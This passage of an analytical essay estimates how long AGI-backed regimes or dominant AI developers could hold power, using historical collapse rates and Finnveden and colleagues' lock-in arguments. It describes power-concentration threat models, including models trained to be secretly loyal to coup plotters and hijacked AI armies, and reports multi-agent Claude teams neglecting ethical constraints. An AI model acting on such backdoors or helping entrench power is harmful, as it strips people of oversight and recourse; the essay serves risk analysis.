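Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have been short-lived mainly because their founders died, and writes that "succession is the key to longevity" (extracts from a book chapter, posted on Econlib, 2005). The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao's. He says a regime could try to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas, but it would then fall behind the countries those ideas came from. He concludes that the greatest dangers are movement towards a world government and technology that solves the problem of succession.

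Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand at 5%, according to Econlib (2008). Only 3.5% of empires would last that long at the rate at which those in Ciliberti's data ended. Caplan would therefore have to expect such a government to be more durable than an ordinary empire even if exactly one were certain to arise, and much more durable if, as he presumably thinks, that is far from certain.

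He has also said that if Stalin had not aged, there is an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Sandberg had fitted a statistical model to records of political leaders and estimated that, without ageing, dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average. They now last about 12 years, and most lose power to the people around them.

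If the risk of losing power is the same every year, Sandberg's estimate implies that ageing causes only about a quarter of it:

1/12 ≈ 8.3% a year with ageing

1/16 ≈ 6.3% a year without

A dictator facing a 6.3% annual risk has about a 1% chance of surviving another 70 years, roughly the time since Stalin died. Caplan's 80% implies an annual risk of about 0.3%. Stalin's risk would probably have been somewhere in between. Sandberg found that the risk is highest just after a dictator takes over and falls as he gets rid of competitors, which Stalin had been doing for decades.

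We also learn little from an average about the rare ruler who could keep power for a thousand years. If 2% of dictators would rule permanently once they stopped ageing, we could hardly tell from the data, but those few would matter most. Old age may also be a growing share of the risk to dictators. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, reports that their average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Possible reasons include better medicine and better methods of keeping power. If dictators are getting better at surviving their rivals, more of them will die of old age in office, and ending ageing would add more than four years.

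Ageing threatens an organisation less than it threatens a person. China's system of government, for example, long outlasted its emperors and dynasties. A developer whose managers retire in the usual way would gain little from AI that never dies, but a dictator would gain more, because AI officials could keep following his wishes after his death. That would solve succession in Caplan's sense, provided the officials' goals stayed the same.

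### Technology that favours new values

Rulers can lose power without doing anything wrong when an invention helps people with different values. Agriculture brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and societies that had valued equality came to accept rank. The printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Finnveden and colleagues expect this to stop once civilisation has made all the important inventions. It could stop earlier if one power were so far ahead that no invention could help a weak group enough to matter. AI could also weaken the link between technology and values. States used to need merchants and scientists to get the benefits of trade and science, and those people brought their own politics. AI workers could provide the same benefits without making demands of their own.

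In the short run, though, AGI would make this source of instability worse. Transistors can switch far faster than neurons can fire, and Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up both technological progress and the social processes that lead to wars, so a single year might bring a great deal of upheaval. They see this as a reason for leaders to work on stability early, in order to survive. But it is also a reason to expect that many of those leaders would fall before that work took effect. IBM had plenty of money and good engineers when the microprocessor arrived, and it still lost its dominance of the computer industry.

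A dominant power could also ban further inventions, but only if it had no rivals who would carry on inventing.

### Internal rebellion

Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers rebelled or stood aside while others did. If AI systems that shared the government's goal ran the army and the civil service, no one in either would have a reason to defect. People outside the government could still rebel, but they would face a much stronger opponent that didn't need them. 80,000 Hours points out that they also couldn't exert pressure by striking if their labour had no value.

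The most convincing part of the case that AGI would make power last is that rulers would no longer depend on human soldiers, who can turn against them. Every earlier ruler faced this danger, including the East India Company, many of whose soldiers rebelled in 1857. The argument is convincing because it doesn't require world domination. A government would escape the danger by controlling a reliable AI army in one country.

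But an AI army might make some coups easier. In 1967, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small groups can succeed because the rest of the army hesitates, unsure what is happening or who will win. With AI soldiers, the plotters might need even fewer people. Someone who trained the models could make them secretly loyal to the plotters, and a hacker might take over many of them at once. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about defence, because a hack could do more damage if one system ran everything.

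The danger of rebellion would therefore shift from thousands of soldiers to the few people who could alter the models. Such people can fall out, as OpenAI's board and chief executive did in 2023. A coup by one of them would replace whoever held power but leave it just as concentrated.

### Whether the AI's goals would stay the same

All of this assumes that the AI systems keep the goals they started with. Perfect storage doesn't guarantee that, because an AI that runs anything has to keep learning. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits and intuitions, so new experiences can change them. If AGI turns out to be similar, its goals could drift too. Words can also change meaning. For example, an AI instructed to preserve democracy would have to decide what that required if most of the population were digital minds.

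Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its AI workers to a tested state, and have less-experienced copies supervise those that have to learn a lot. For an important decision, it could run many copies of the original AI, give each the evidence in a different order, and follow the majority.

Voting among copies removes random drift for the same reason that spare copies protect data, but it doesn't help when the same thing changes every copy. Suppose that once in 10,000 years, on average, the institution comes across an argument that persuades any AI of that type to abandon its goal. The goal will then last about 10,000 years on average, however many copies vote.

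An institution worried about such arguments could refuse to look for them. Finnveden and colleagues say it could halt progress in philosophy and, in the extreme case, all technological and social change. Given this option, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while completely stagnant.

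A developer with competitors a few months behind can't stop its AI from learning without losing its lead, but letting the AI learn risks drift. This is much like Caplan's dilemma, in which a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas or fall behind. The best protection against drift, stopping the AI from learning, is therefore available only to a power that has already beaten everyone else.

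An organisation can also drift even if none of its members do. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, copies of one Claude model working as a team neglected ethical constraints that a single copy took into account.

Hanson objects more generally that nothing complicated stays the same for long. Companies, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software could in principle run for ever, yet programmers find that it "rots". He explains why in another post on Overcoming Bias. You can keep a car going by replacing its parts, because the parts are separate. When a company or a large program adapts to new conditions, its parts become tangled, and each change makes the next one harder. Programmers can slow this by reorganising the code. They have stopped it mostly in systems that are small and simple, face a stable environment, or receive enormous redesign work.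 Hanson still argued in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025) that large programs inevitably rot.

The evidence on organisations is less clear than Hanson suggests. Old listed companies are no more likely to disappear than young ones, and Scheffer and colleagues found that a state's risk of collapse rises for two centuries and then levels off. An AI institution could also restore a clean copy of its original software, whereas a company cannot restore its original staff. But the copy would lack information about everything that had happened since, and updating it would bring back the risk of drift.

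Hanson himself gives one exception, generalist species, which have kept adapting for millions of years. He suspects that this has required large, continuing sacrifices. If so, a dominant institution might avoid decay, since it could make similar sacrifices and keep its environment stable. A developer in a close race would probably put its resources into staying ahead instead.

### How far the risk would have to fall

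A mean life of 298 years has to grow about 3,400-fold to reach a million years:

1,000,000 / 298 ≈ 3,400

If the annual risk is constant, it has to fall by the same factor. Even then, the institution would have only a 37% chance of reaching its millionth year. For a 99% chance, the risk would have to fall more than 300,000-fold.

Removing some of the causes of collapse reduces the risk much less than one might expect, because the total risk is the sum of the risks from each cause. As an illustration, each of the four causes could account for a quarter of the annual risk.

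| What AGI removes | Mean life |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 298 years |
| One cause | 397 years |
| Two causes | 596 years |
| Three causes | 1,192 years |
| Three causes, and 99.9% of the fourth | about 1.2 million years |

An institution that had completely solved three of the four problems would still last only about as long as the Roman and Byzantine Empires did. This estimate changes little if the four problems caused unequal shares of past collapses. In Bennett's computer simulation of the Old World, neighbours annexed 70% of all states. If that were also true of real empires, ending foreign conquest would raise their mean lifespan to about a thousand years.

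So AGI would have to almost eliminate every risk, including any that aren't on the list. Greatly reducing some of them wouldn't be enough. For example, one estimate that Finnveden and colleagues cite puts the chance of a natural disaster destroying civilisation at one in 10,000 per century. That risk alone would limit a civilisation like ours to an average life of a million years, though they expect an AI civilisation to survive most such disasters.

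Faster change works in the other direction. If politics and technology ran a hundred times faster and AGI removed none of the causes, the mean life would fall to

298 / 100 ≈ 3 years

Removing three of the four equal causes would bring it back up to only 12 years. Asteroids would arrive no more often than before, but wars, inventions and palace plots might well become more frequent, and they have ended far more states.

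### The years before dominance is secure

No AI developer has the uncontested dominance that *AGI and Lock-in* starts from. According to 80,000 Hours, no company's revenue amounts to even 1% of the world's GDP. One way to become dominant would be to grow faster than everyone else until the rest of the world hardly mattered. Suppose a country produced half of the world's output and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%. To get from 50% to 99%, the ratio of its output to everyone else's has to rise from 1 to 99, which takes

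ln 99 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 20 years

According to 80,000 Hours, this would also require the country to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. The country would have to accept the risk that a faction inside it might later do the same to the other factions. Competitors now catch up with leading AI models within months, so keeping the technology secret for twenty years would be very hard. A military route might be quicker, but it would give other countries a stronger reason to attack first.

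On the other hand, a power doesn't need to be safe for a million years from the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could first make itself stable for a few decades, use that time to become stable for a few centuries, and so on. This could work surprisingly well. Suppose a developer starts with a 2% annual risk of losing its position, about the same as for the industrial giants of 1912, and manages to halve that risk every 20 years. Added up over all future years, the risk comes to

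0.02 × 20 / ln 2 ≈ 0.58

and the chance that the developer never loses its position is e^(−0.58), or about 56%. More than half of the danger comes in the first 20 years.

If threats to the developer developed a hundred times faster but the risk still took 20 years to halve, its chance of lasting would be practically zero. If it also became more stable a hundred times faster, so that the risk halved every ten weeks, the chance would be 56% again. The outcome depends on whether AGI speeds up the search for stability more than it speeds up the threats. The developer would have AI working on its own security, but so would its rivals, at least until it left them behind.

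### How much the historical record still counts

We should examine the causes of imperial collapse one at a time, because AGI could remove some and leave others in place. Past mutinies are of little use for predicting the behavior of an army of machines that can't mutiny, but past coalitions are more relevant because AGI doesn't stop other countries from feeling threatened.

80,000 Hours argues that concentrated power would reinforce itself, since those who take over institutions can use them to gain money and control information, then use both to take over more institutions. The East India Company's power also reinforced itself, since its conquests paid for further conquests, but it still lost everything. A ruler who no longer needed the cooperation of large numbers of people would be new. Every state and company in the historical data needed that cooperation, so we can't use their average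 lifetimes to estimate how long such a ruler would last.

It is possible to give the record some weight without relying on it completely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI really does remove the causes of collapse, so that a dominant power would last indefinitely, and a 90% chance that the old rate of 1/298 a year still applies. The chance of lasting a thousand years is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.035 ≈ 0.13

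instead of 3.5%. The chance of lasting a million years is 10%, all of which comes from the possibility that AGI changes everything. For a period that long, the historical rate hardly matters, and the answer depends almost entirely on how convincing one finds the argument about causes. Nor would people find out quickly who was right. If the dominant power were still there after 300 years, the 10% should rise only to about 23%.

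The 10% figure is invented, and the published judgements are vague. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a permanent totalitarian regime is not particularly likely, because it would have to overcome serious technical problems as well as resistance at home and abroad. The guide to extreme power concentration expresses more concern, but it also says power might stay distributed. The feedback loop in AI research could be weak, governments might respond in time, and people who wanted to seize power might not trust their own AI enough to try.

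Finnveden and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on how the AGI transition goes. If there is some fixed chance each year that the world enters a state it can never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of this having happened reaches 50% after about 700 years. This is a reason to take lock-in seriously, but not to expect it from today's leading developers, because the power that locks itself in could be one that doesn't exist yet.
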